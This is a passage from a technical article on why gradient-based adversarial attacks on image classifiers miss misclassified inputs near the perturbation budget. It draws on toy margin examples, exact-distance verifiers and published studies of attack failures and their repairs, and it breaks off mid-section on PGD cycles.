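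Bubeck and colleagues tested their result on 10,000 random network-input pairs for each combination of sizes. In networks with one hidden layer, more than 50 inputs and more than 50 hidden units, one gradient step changed the sign of the output every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached 100% but had to be larger. Daniely and Schacham tested networks of 2 to 8 layers trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the MNIST images to a norm of 28, which makes the theorem's typical distance, ‖x‖/√d, equal to 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found a misclassified input a few units away.

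A small perturbation δ̂ should be easy to find because the gradient can't change direction much over a short path. This doesn't depend on how much of the ball is adversarial, and a single step can succeed even when that share is close to zero.

The theorems don't establish how far this extends on the networks that researchers usually attack. They guarantee near-linearity only at distances from the original input much smaller than √d. A corner of the allowed ball is ε√d away from that input, and a random start is typically a little more than half as far. A ball with a fixed ε therefore extends beyond the region the theorems cover, however large d is. Bubeck and colleagues warn that the landscape may be very complicated at that scale. An error with a δ̂ close to ε may also lie in that outer region.

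### How linear are trained networks?

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found a pattern in trained networks that a linear classifier would also show. They let PGD change only a random subset of the coordinates and varied the subset's size and the budget. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a larger network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet50 (a standard network for photographs) on 10,000 ImageNet images.

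For ℓ∞ attacks, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε · k/n, where ε is the attack's budget, k is the number of coordinates it may change, and n is the total number of coordinates. An attack on a quarter of the coordinates with four times the budget did about as well as an attack on all of them. For attacks limited by Euclidean length, the factor was √(k/n) instead of k/n, so twice the budget was enough.

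The linear classifier explains both factors. If PGD may change only some of the coordinates, only their weights count in the formula for δ̂. A random quarter of the coordinates holds about a quarter of ‖w‖₁, so the nearest error PGD can reach is about four times as far away. For Euclidean length, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁, and a random quarter of the coordinates holds about half of it, so the distance about doubles. The rule partly fails when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, because the distance then depends on the single largest weight, which a random subset may not include.

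This is good evidence that linear behaviour explains a lot about when PGD succeeds, even on a large network. It is weaker evidence about misses. Godfrey and colleagues recorded whether PGD succeeded, not whether an error existed, so the failures they counted include both inputs with no error within reach and inputs where PGD missed one. They would have found the same regularity if PGD had missed the same share of vulnerable inputs at every value of ε · k/n.

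Other results show that networks can be nonlinear within the ε-ball. In a two-class linear classifier, every successful perturbation moves the input at least partly along the gradient of the loss at the original input. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against this gradient, and larger perturbations aligned with it less. Bubeck and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial training can make a network fairly robust to one-step attacks but still vulnerable to attacks with many steps. If the network were linear across the ball, a single step of size ε would work as well as many smaller ones.

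The networks for which we know how attack success varies with distance bend in relatively few places. A ReLU network can bend only where a unit switches on or off. On average, 121 of 4,804 units were possibly unstable on the network trained for a budget of 0.1, compared with 116, 151 and 173 on the networks trained for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. More units could therefore bend the margin on the networks with the two largest budgets, where PGD also missed the largest shares of vulnerable inputs. With only four networks, this may be a coincidence, and the counts don't show whether any of the bends stopped a run.

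Path length alone can't explain why attack success fell near each network's own budget, because it should have made success fall at a similar distance on all four networks. Training may have made each network more linear only within its own budget. On the network trained for 0.1, the number of units that might switch did rise abruptly once Tjeng and colleagues allowed perturbations larger than 0.102.

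### A competing end point

With more than two classes, PGD can miss errors even if every score is linear. It may start towards a class that can't overtake the true one within the ball, and never turn towards a class that can. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) illustrates this with a sketch of the loss in which the first gradient points towards one wrong class, but the only error within the ball belongs to another.

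A one-coordinate example makes it possible to calculate the basin. Let s be the distance that the coordinate has moved from its original value, with a budget of ε = 0.3, so that s lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The true class has two rivals, A and B, and its lead over each of them is linear in s:

lead over A: s + 0.66 − δ̂
lead over B: 10 · (δ̂ − s)

The margin is the smaller of the two leads. It peaks at c = δ̂ − 0.06, where both leads are 0.6. To the right of the peak, the margin falls to zero at s = δ̂, where B overtakes the true class. To the left, the margin also falls as A gets closer, but A never catches up, and the true class still leads by 0.36 − δ̂ at the left edge of the ball.

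An attack that minimizes the margin moves downhill from wherever it starts. Every start to the right of the peak leads to the error, and every start to the left leads to a harmless minimum at the left edge. The basin therefore runs from c to ε, and

p = (ε − c) / (2ε)

For δ̂ = 0.10, the peak is at 0.04 and p is 43%. For δ̂ = 0.28, the peak is at 0.22 and p is 13%. A run from the original input, at s = 0, is deterministic. It misses whenever the peak lies to the right of s = 0, that is, when δ̂ exceeds 0.06.

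The basin depends on the loss as well as the classifier. Cross-entropy depends on both rivals' scores at once, and B's score changes ten times as fast as A's. The gradient therefore starts pointing towards B to the left of the peak, and the basin starts at c − 0.21 instead of c. This raises p to 78% for δ̂ = 0.10 and to 48% for δ̂ = 0.28.

Now suppose there are five such coordinates, and each step moves every coordinate down the side of its peak where it started. If the classifier errs only when all five end up on the right, all five have to start there, so the attack succeeds with probability p⁵. If one is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

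| | δ̂ = 0.10 | δ̂ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate: adversarial share of the ball | 33% | 3.3% |
| One coordinate: p when minimizing the margin | 43% | 13% |
| One coordinate: p with cross-entropy | 78% | 48% |
| Five coordinates, all needed: p when minimizing the margin | 1.5% | 0.004% |
| Five coordinates, one enough: p when minimizing the margin | 94% | 51% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real networks. In each row, success falls as δ̂ grows, but it can fall from 94% to 51% or from 1.5% to almost nothing, depending on how the coordinates combine. Tjeng and colleagues measured high success at small δ̂ and a fall near the budget, which looks more like the last row. An input that can be misclassified in several separate ways would produce a similar pattern.

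In this example, the basin shrinks with the adversarial region because it consists of that region plus a strip to its left with an assumed fixed width of 0.06. If the peak between the error and the harmless minimum stayed at −0.2 while the error moved from 0.10 to 0.28, p would be 83% throughout. Success therefore falls only if this peak moves outwards with the error, which the definition of a basin does not guarantee.

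The example also does not reproduce the difference between networks at equal δ̂. For δ̂ = 0.10, enlarging the ball from 0.2 to 0.4 raises p from 40% to 45%, the opposite of what Tjeng and colleagues saw. A larger ball could lower p if it included more harmless minima.

### Looking for basins in the paths of real attacks

A theorem in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) is also consistent with PGD having several possible end points. For sufficiently wide networks and small enough budgets, the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, PGD ends close to some local minimum of the function it minimizes on the surface of a Euclidean ball. It doesn't guarantee that this minimum is the lowest or that the classifier errs there.

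The loss doesn't reliably show which kind of end point a run has reached. Mądry and colleagues started 20 runs from random points around the same image and found that the loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a few steps. The loss would also level off in a run that gets stuck at a harmless minimum of the margin.

Durgule recorded one 20-step run from a random start for each of 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images on each network. Adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similarly stable gradients from step to step. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. These are averages over many images with one run each, so they can't show how the ball around any one image divides into basins. Mapping those basins would take many runs on the same image, recording where each one started and whether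 it reached an error.

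## How small errors in distance become misses near the budget

A gradient attack with no fixed budget can take a wrong path and still find an adversarial example, but further away than necessary. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured this excess in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* by comparing an attack's distances with the exact minimum distances, δ̂. An excess of a few per cent rarely matters when δ̂ is small, but it causes a miss when δ̂ is almost as large as the budget.

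### Comparing an attack with exact distances

The attack they tested, the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class, the target. It uses gradient descent to minimize

d(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

where d(x, x′) is the size of the change. The penalty g is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target's score, or zero if the target already has the highest score. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty.

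Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, a complete verifier that adapts the simplex method for linear programs to ReLU networks, to find the true minimum distance. Reluplex determines whether any valid input within a distance δ of the original receives the target class. They used these checks to narrow the interval from 0 to the attack's distance until its ends were less than 0.001 apart, and took the upper end as the minimal distance.

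Reluplex is slow, so the network had to be small. It had three layers with 24 neurons in each, and it classified 97% of MNIST test digits correctly. The researchers also trained a second version adversarially, using the method of Mądry and colleagues. They picked ten test images and used each of the nine other digits as the target in turn, which made 90 searches per network. The ℓ∞ results were:

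| Network | Searches | Attack's average distance | Average distance after Reluplex | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal training | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |

When a search ran out of time, the researchers used the smallest distance Reluplex had found by then, so the average gaps over all 90 searches are lower bounds. On the normally trained network, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 in the searches that finished and about 0.078 in the other 52, so the 11.6% figure may not hold for inputs with a larger δ̂.

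In many cases the gap was much larger than the average, with the nearest example 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. For an image of a nine on the adversarially trained network, the gaps ranged from 21% to 47%, depending on the target. Carlini and colleagues found that when the attack did badly for one target, it often did badly for the others too.

Ordinary evaluations accept any wrong class, so an evaluator could run the attack on all nine targets and keep the closest result. This helps if the attack does well on the nearest class or one almost as near. But if the gap is at least 21% for every target, it is also at least 21% for the closest result.

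### A small step towards the nearest error

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gaps to local minima. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent for most targets first moved away from the nearest adversarial example, then converged to one farther away.

They also tried changing the starting point. Gradient descent reached the nearest example, which they knew from Reluplex, when they first took a small step towards it from the original image. Random steps did not help significantly.

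This suggests that the original image lay just outside the basin of the nearest example. A random step is unlikely to cross the basin's edge because it makes little progress in any particular direction. For an image with 784 pixels, a random step would typically have to be about 28 times as long as a direct step to move equally far towards the nearest example, and half of random steps move away from it.

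The test is good evidence for basins because it changes only the starting point. But Carlini and colleagues describe it in two sentences and don't report how many searches they repeated, how long the steps were, or how often gradient descent reached the nearest example. The test also can't be used as an attack, since it requires knowing the nearest example in advance.

### From a distance gap to a miss

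Suppose a minimal-norm attack finds an adversarial example at distance d. The distance gap r is the fraction by which δ̂ is smaller than d:

r = 1 − δ̂/d, and therefore d = δ̂/(1 − r)

At a budget of ε, the attack succeeds if d is at most ε, or equivalently if δ̂ is at most (1 − r) · ε. It misses every input whose δ̂ lies between (1 − r) · ε and ε. This range runs from 0.88ε to ε when r = 0.12, and from 0.6ε to ε when r = 0.4.

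A tiny gap can therefore cause a miss when δ̂ is near the budget, even though a much larger gap can be harmless when δ̂ is well below it. With a budget of 0.100, if δ̂ is 0.050 and r is 0.4, the attack finds an example at 0.083 and succeeds. If δ̂ is 0.099 and r is only 0.02, it finds one at 0.101 and misses.

In practice, r varies between inputs. If its distribution does not depend on δ̂, the success rate at a given δ̂ is

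success rate = P( r ≤ 1 − δ̂/ε )

As δ̂ approaches ε, the largest gap that still allows success shrinks to zero, so the success rate falls. The table below shows this for an invented set of inputs, of which 40% have a gap of 0.02, 30% a gap of 0.10, 20% a gap of 0.20 and 10% a gap of 0.40. The average gap is about 0.12, and the last column shows the result if every input had that gap.

| δ̂/ε | Largest gap that still allows success | Success rate with varied gaps | Success rate if every gap is 0.12 |
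|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

With varied gaps, the success rate is high when δ̂ is small and falls steeply as δ̂ nears the budget, the same pattern Tjeng and colleagues found for PGD.

The share of vulnerable inputs that the attack misses depends on how many lie close to the budget. If their δ̂ values are spread evenly between 0 and ε, the attack misses an input with gap r with probability r, so the share missed equals the average gap, which is 12% in both columns. If inputs instead become more common in proportion to δ̂, and every input has a gap of 0.12, the attack misses 1 − 0.88², or about 23%. Gaps of about 12% could produce the shares that PGD missed on three of the four networks of Tjeng and colleagues, but the 43% on the network trained for 0.4 would require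 larger gaps or many more inputs near the budget.

### Does the gap depend on δ̂?

The formula for the success rate assumes that the average gap is the same at every δ̂. The evidence for this is mixed. Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 searches that finished on both networks. Adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, but the average gap hardly changed, from 12.3% to 11.2%. They also note that large relative gaps did not always occur at large distances.

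The averages suggest, however, that relative gaps in the adversarially trained network were somewhat smaller at longer distances. The individual gaps averaged 11.6%, but the average distance fell by only 8.5%, from 0.211 to 0.193. Longer distances count for more in the 8.5% figure, so it can be lower only if they tended to have smaller relative gaps.

Marro and Lombardi found a close relationship between attack distances and exact ones in UG100, their dataset of small networks. The distance to the closest example from any of their seven attacks accounted for more than 99% of the variation in δ̂ on average (R² above 0.99). A roughly constant relative gap between that distance and δ̂ would produce this. The result is weaker evidence about a single attack, because when one of the seven fails, another can make up for it.

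If gaps shrink as δ̂ grows, attacks should succeed more often near the budget than the formula predicts from an average gap. The success rate would still fall there, because even a very small gap causes a miss when δ̂ is close enough to ε.

### Why this is only an analogy for PGD

A minimal-norm attack succeeds exactly when δ̂ is at most (1 − r) · ε. PGD works differently because it never leaves the allowed ball. A minimal-norm attack that heads towards a distant error will reach it and return a distance above ε. PGD heading the same way would stop at the edge of the ball, where it might get stuck or slide along the edge to a nearer error.

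PGD can also succeed at one budget and fail at a larger one, because it runs a new search for each budget, with a different ball, different random starts and often a different step size. This can't happen with a minimal-norm attack.

Even so, the same local minima could affect both kinds of attack. Suppose an input has one error region that is close but hard to reach and another that is further away but easy to reach. If the budget is much larger than δ̂, the ball contains both regions and an attack can succeed by finding the easy one, but if the budget is only slightly larger, the ball contains only the hard one. PGD would then fail because of the same local minima that make a minimal-norm attack return too large a distance.

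### A prediction that fails across networks

The gap account also predicts that, for a fixed δ̂, success can only rise or stay level as the budget grows, as long as the network and therefore the gaps stay the same. For example, when δ̂ = 0.10, a minimal-norm attack succeeds with any gap up to 50% at a budget of 0.2 and up to 75% at a budget of 0.4. The one-coordinate example in the previous section leads to the same prediction.

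Tjeng and colleagues found the opposite when they compared networks. At equal δ̂, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets, provided that δ̂ was well below both budgets. If either account is right, networks trained for larger budgets must have loss landscapes that make errors harder to find.

The difference would have to be large. In the one-coordinate example, the peak that separates the error from the harmless minimum is 0.06 from the error. The peak would have to be less than 0.02 from the error for success at a budget of 0.4 to drop below the 40% calculated for a budget of 0.2. In the gap account, gaps above 75% would have to be more common on the network trained for 0.4 than gaps above 50% on the network trained for 0.2. The largest gap that Carlini and colleagues mention for an individual ℓ∞ search is 47%, which is too small to cause a miss on either network at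 δ̂ = 0.10.

The distance gap therefore explains the fall near the budget better than it explains the differences between networks. Extra harmless minima in the larger balls could also contribute to these differences. Running a minimal-norm attack on the same four networks would help separate these explanations. Its success at a given δ̂ can't fall just because the budget is larger, so if it did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets, the networks themselves would have to be the cause.

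### How large are the gaps of other attacks?

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, found a larger gap for the Carlini-Wagner attack when they measured changes by Euclidean length. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and every score is linear inside each region. Their exact method, GeoCert, starts in the region containing the original input and works outwards, always crossing the nearest side it has not yet crossed. When the nearest remaining side is part of the decision boundary, its distance is δ̂. On a small set of MNIST images displayed in the paper, the exact distances were on average 31.6% shorter than the attack's.

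Marro and Lombardi report how far attack distances exceed δ̂, as a percentage of δ̂. An excess of 19% corresponds to a gap of 0.19/1.19, or 16%. With this conversion, the average gaps can be compared:

| Source | Attack | Images | Average gap | Misses begin at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | MNIST | 12% | 0.88ε |
| Jordan and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean | MNIST | 32% | 0.68ε |
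| Marro and Lombardi | PGD with a search over budgets, ℓ∞ | MNIST | 10% | 0.90ε |
| Marro and Lombardi | PGD with a search over budgets, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 0.84ε |
| Marro and Lombardi | Best of seven attacks, ℓ∞ | MNIST | 4% | 0.96ε |
| Marro and Lombardi | Best of seven attacks, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 0.98ε |

The last column applies the average gap to every input. The rows come from different networks, so comparing them isn't a reliable way to rank the attacks.

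Later minimal-norm attacks try to reduce the gap by staying close to the original input throughout the search. FAB, for example, repeats these steps:

1. Approximate each score by a linear function at the current point, so that the boundary between the true class and each other class becomes a flat plane.
2. Choose the plane nearest to the current point.
3. Find the valid point on this plane that is nearest to the current point, and the one that is nearest to the original input.
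4. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly past the plane.
5. If the classifier errs there, record the distance if it is the smallest so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original input.

Using the point nearest to the original input steers the search towards closer errors. DeepFool, an older attack based on similar planes, doesn't use this point and stops at the first error it finds.

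In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each, using 100 restarts for both attacks. Average robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ tests was 45.5% under FAB and 46.1% under PGD, so FAB found slightly more adversarial examples. FAB was also faster on 1,000 MNIST images, taking 1,613 seconds to cover all five budgets compared with 3,825 for PGD, which needed new runs for each budget. But FAB did worse in its worst case, where it left robust accuracy 17.1 percentage points higher than the best attack did, compared with 10.7 points for PGD.

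AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, is a more recent comparison on larger networks. It allows each attack up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per input. On CIFAR-10, the two best ℓ∞ attacks were versions of APGD, with scores of 97.6 and 97.5. FAB was not in the top five. The worst implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack had one of the lowest scores, 62.5, although Cinà and colleagues had shortened the attack's usual run to fit the limit.

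The choice of implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet, one version of APGD scored 97 in the ℓ∞ tests, while the original code scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy, while the other version used a loss based on differences between the model's class scores.

These scores are not average distance gaps. To compute them, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the budget and compare the area under an attack's curve with the area under the curve for the best result on each input. This is equivalent to the following formula, with sums over the inputs that the classifier gets right:

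score = Σ max(ε₀ − d, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − d*)

Here d is the attack's distance, d* is the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found for that input, and ε₀ is the largest d* of any input. The published score is the average over several networks, multiplied by 100.

The same score can correspond to very different gaps. If the values of d* are spread evenly between 0 and ε₀, and the attack's distances all exceed them by the same proportion, a score of 97.6 means a gap of 2.4%. If almost every d* is a tenth of ε₀, the same score means a gap of about 18%.

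AttackBench compares each attack with the best attack result, not with δ̂, so it can't detect a closer adversarial example that every attack misses. If an attack has a gap of 2.5% relative to the best result, and the best result has a gap of 4% relative to δ̂, the attack's true gap is 1 − 0.975 · 0.96, or 6.4%. The 4% figure comes from the small MNIST networks in UG100, and the corresponding figure for the networks in AttackBench is unknown.

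## What stops an attack before it reaches an error

A gradient attack can miss an adversarial example because of a fixable fault in the optimiser (the attack's settings and code), such as too few steps. Even a well-configured run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss or another obstacle in the loss landscape.

### Six failures and how to detect them

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, divide failures along similar lines and give an automatic test for each of six:

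| Failure | When the indicator triggers | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable gradients | The gradient at the input is zero or the code can't compute it | Use a simple substitute for the derivative of the troublesome component |
| Noisy gradients | The loss at 100 points very close to the input differs from the loss there by 10% or more on average | Average over many nearby points |
| Faulty code | The run visited an error but returned a point that isn't one | Return the best point |
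| Unfinished run | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Attack on a stand-in | The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Attack the complete defence |
| Unreachable error | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

They attribute the first two failures to the landscape and the rest to the optimiser. The last failure fits poorly in the optimiser group, because its usual causes, local optima and flat regions, are features of the landscape.

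Pintor and colleagues then repeated the original attacks on seven defences, using 100 test inputs for each, and repaired the faults that the indicators had found:

| Defence | Main problems with the original attack | Robust accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | saturated softmax | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | noisy gradients, last point returned | 67% | 9% |
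| Random input transformations | noisy gradients, last point returned | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | steps too small | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | attack on a stand-in | 74% | 1% |
| Network with a rejection class | steps too small, wrong class | 75% | 3% |

The researchers chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown that the evaluations of them were wrong. The results therefore show how badly such faults can distort an evaluation, but not how common they are. An ordinary adversarially trained network had 48% robust accuracy under PGD, and none of the indicators triggered.

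### A peak in the loss that isn't an error

Suppose there are two classes and one coordinate, which can move by s between −0.3 and 0.3, and the margin is

m(s) = −s + 2 · max(0, s + 0.1) − 4 · max(0, s − 0.1)

The margin is 0.2 at the original input, s = 0. It falls to 0.1 at s = −0.1 and rises again further left. It rises to 0.3 at s = 0.1, then falls to zero at s = 0.2. An attack that starts at the original input moves left and ends near s = −0.1, where the loss has a local maximum but the classifier is still correct.

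Taking more steps won't help, and neither will replacing cross-entropy with the margin. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so it rises whenever the margin falls, and both losses move the attack in the same direction. A different starting point can help, because every start to the right of 0.1 leads to the error. These starts make up 33% of the ball at a budget of 0.3 and 26% at 0.21, so the obstacle gets slightly worse as the budget approaches δ̂.

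Pintor and colleagues found some evidence that runs often get stuck on networks that are not obviously broken. They attacked six published robust classifiers without limiting the perturbation, except that the image had to stay valid. The allowed set then includes images of every class, so errors must exist. The attacks still failed on two to five of ten inputs for five of the classifiers, and on all ten for the sixth. Because these runs could travel far outside the usual ball, the results don't measure how often an attack gets stuck within it.

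### Heading for the wrong class

In the earlier example with rival classes A and B, only B could overtake the true class within a budget of 0.3. When δ̂ = 0.28, an attack that minimized the margin succeeded from 13% of random starts. It failed from the rest because it moved towards A.

A targeted attack avoids this by minimizing the true class's lead over one chosen class. The lead over B is 10 · (0.28 − s), which always decreases as s increases, so the attack now succeeds from every start. This requires a separate run for each wrong class. AutoAttack, for instance, includes runs against nine target classes. With the old loss, more random starts would also eventually find the error, but more steps would not.

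This obstacle depends strongly on how close δ̂ is to the budget. If the budget is 0.4 instead of 0.3, A can also overtake the true class, at s = −0.38. Runs that move toward A then also end in an error, and p rises from 13% to 100%.

In the same example, all six indicators can fail to trigger. A run from the original input has a smooth, nonzero gradient and finishes at the edge of the ball. Without a limit on the perturbation, it would continue to −0.38 and succeed, so the test for unreachable errors wouldn't trigger either. Pintor and colleagues warn that a more powerful attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers. This is likely for misses near the budget, because removing the limit lets the attack reach easier errors.

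Attacks on the defence with a rejection class had a related problem. Some runs ended in that class, which is meant for suspicious inputs, and this doesn't count as a success. The repaired attack steered away from the class but also took more steps, so the new loss may not explain the whole fall from 75% to 3%.

### A saturated softmax

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of class i and p_i its probability, the cross-entropy loss for the true class y is

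L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ e^(z_j)

Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, with the sum over all wrong classes i

With two classes, the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, so

∇L = −∇m / (1 + e^m)

The gradient therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit of margin. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so this shrinking wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, where the smallest number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. The sum 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1 once e^(−m) is 2⁻²⁴ or less, which happens at a margin of about 16.6. Above that margin, the computed p_y is exactly 1, the loss is 0, and the term with ∇z_y is 0.

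The term for the wrong class stays nonzero at much larger margins, because single precision can store very small numbers. It becomes zero at a margin of about 104, or about 87 on hardware that replaces the smallest numbers with zero. Between 17 and 87, the attack still has a direction, which raises the wrong class's score without taking the true class's score into account. Gradient entries can also shrink to zero at smaller margins during backpropagation.

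*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 2⁻²³ as an upper bound on the rounding error. If ∇m has size 1, this bound allows an error as large as the gradient at a margin of about 15.9, which agrees with this calculation.

Dividing all scores by 100 changes neither the predictions nor δ̂, but it can restore the gradient. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method that controls neural level sets. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made PGD much more effective. Using 100-step attacks, Yu and colleagues report 79.12% robust accuracy for the same defence with cross-entropy and 40.07% with a margin loss.

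Such large differences are unusual. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks in their ℓ∞ tests, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss changed robust accuracy by less than 3 points, and on three of them the margin loss did worse. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found a difference of more than 7% between cross-entropy PGD and stronger attacks on four of 19 models.

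Yu and colleagues also attribute the smaller differences to rounding. Their loss, which rescales the scores before every step, lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points on those 14 networks. But with ten classes, rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient, so the improvement could have come from that change.

The best remedy for saturation is to use another loss or rescale the scores. More steps don't help when the gradient is exactly zero, and another starting point helps only if the margin there is much smaller. Saturation doesn't necessarily get worse as δ̂ approaches ε, because multiplying the scores by 100 can cause it without changing where the errors are. Within one network, though, inputs with large margins may also tend to have large δ̂.

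The best loss depends on the network. On the distilled network, APGD left robust accuracy at 99% with cross-entropy and at 0% with a ratio loss, which divides the margin by another difference between scores. On the network with a rejection class, the scores were often nearly equal, which made the divisor tiny. There, APGD left robust accuracy at 20% with the ratio loss and at 2% with cross-entropy.

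### Flat regions from inactive ReLUs

The toy network used earlier to explain the verifier has a margin of 0.2 − h, where h = max(0, 10x − 5.5) and x is the pixel value. The original input is at x = 0.50, and the nearest error is at 0.57. The ReLU is off below 0.55, so the margin is constant there and its gradient is zero. A gradient attack that starts from the original input therefore never moves, however many steps it takes. A different loss would not help, because none of the scores changes in this region.

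A random start succeeds if it lies above 0.55, where the ReLU is on. With a budget of 0.10, the ball runs from 0.40 to 0.60, and a quarter of it lies above 0.55. The share falls to 19% with a budget of 0.08, and to 14% with a budget of 0.07, which equals δ̂. Flat regions like this should therefore cause more misses as δ̂ approaches ε.

In a real network, the gradient is zero only if every path from the input to the scores is blocked or their contributions cancel. This appears to be rare at the original input. The indicator for unusable gradients did not trigger for the adversarially trained network or for any of the six published classifiers, although a zero gradient on one of the ten inputs checked would have been enough to trigger it. The indicator doesn't check the points an attack run visits later.

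### Jagged gradients

A margin can fall steadily overall while its slope keeps changing direction. Take two classes and

m(s) = 0.2 − s + 0.01 · sin(1000s)

The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.01, so the nearest error is still about 0.2 away. But the slope is −1 + 10 · cos(1000s), which has the wrong sign at 47% of points. With a step size of 0.01, an attack starting at the original input moves left to −0.01, then right to 0, and repeats these two steps forever.

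Averaging the slope over all points within 0.01 of the current one gives a value between −1.54 and −0.46. This always has the right sign, so the same run reaches the error after about 20 steps. Without averaging, more steps don't help, and the attack reaches the error only if a new start lands close to it. That happens for roughly a sixth of starts at a budget of 0.3, but only a few per cent at 0.21.

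Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack that computes one gradient per step at a slightly noisy copy of the current point. It averages this gradient with those from earlier steps, giving less weight to distant ones. They compared the attack with PGD on 1,000 test images per network and allowed each attack 2,000 model evaluations per image, including restarts.

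The averaged attack's success rate was 21.4% higher than PGD's on a CIFAR-10 network with masked gradients, meaning gradients that don't lead an attack to errors that exist. That network's loss surface was nearly flat around the image, with sharp spikes. On a network with a smoother loss surface, the difference was only 0.2%. These figures are probably percentage points, because the largest gain in the paper, 27.1%, corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 27.1% to zero.

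The contrast is smaller on average. Schwinn and colleagues trained five networks with a fast one-step method, like the jagged one, and five with PGD, like the smooth one. Averaging lowered mean accuracy under attack from 43.4% to 37.0% in the first group and from 48.4% to 47.0% in the second. Reusing earlier gradients resembles momentum, but momentum alone doesn't explain the gain, because PGD with momentum did slightly worse than plain PGD on both groups.

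The design of some defences makes the loss surface jagged. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so a tiny change to the input can change which outputs are kept. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient across 2,000 noisy copies of the input, took more steps and returned the best point found. Together, these changes cut robust accuracy from 67% to 9%.

### Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size

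As the linear classifier showed, a run with too few steps can miss errors close to the budget. The original attack on the ensemble of diverse networks took ten steps of 0.003, so from the original input it could move at most 0.030 and couldn't reach the edge of the ball at 0.031. The fall from 48% to 0% with 100 steps suggests that the short runs also missed errors closer to the input. A run that changes direction needs more steps than a straight one.

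The indicator for unfinished runs isn't informative here because it measures the share of the improvement that came in the last ten steps, which is always 100% in a ten-step run.

Taking very small steps has the same effect as taking too few steps. The original attacks on the detector and on the network with a rejection class multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps.

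Larger steps can sometimes get past a landscape obstacle. In the example with the harmless peak at −0.1, a run with steps of 0.04 gets stuck there. A run with steps of 0.6 goes from 0 to the left edge and then to the right edge, where there is an error. APGD uses this by starting with a step size of twice the budget and halving it when progress stalls.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compared choices of loss and step size on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, and 54.00% under APGD. Switching PGD to the margin loss lowered it to 50.42%. So the loss mattered more than the step size on these networks, although a few defences with saturated scores may account for much of the difference.

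### Cycles

Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same steps forever. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) used this to stop runs early when they could no longer succeed. They ran PGD from the original input on 12 robust networks, with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 per image.

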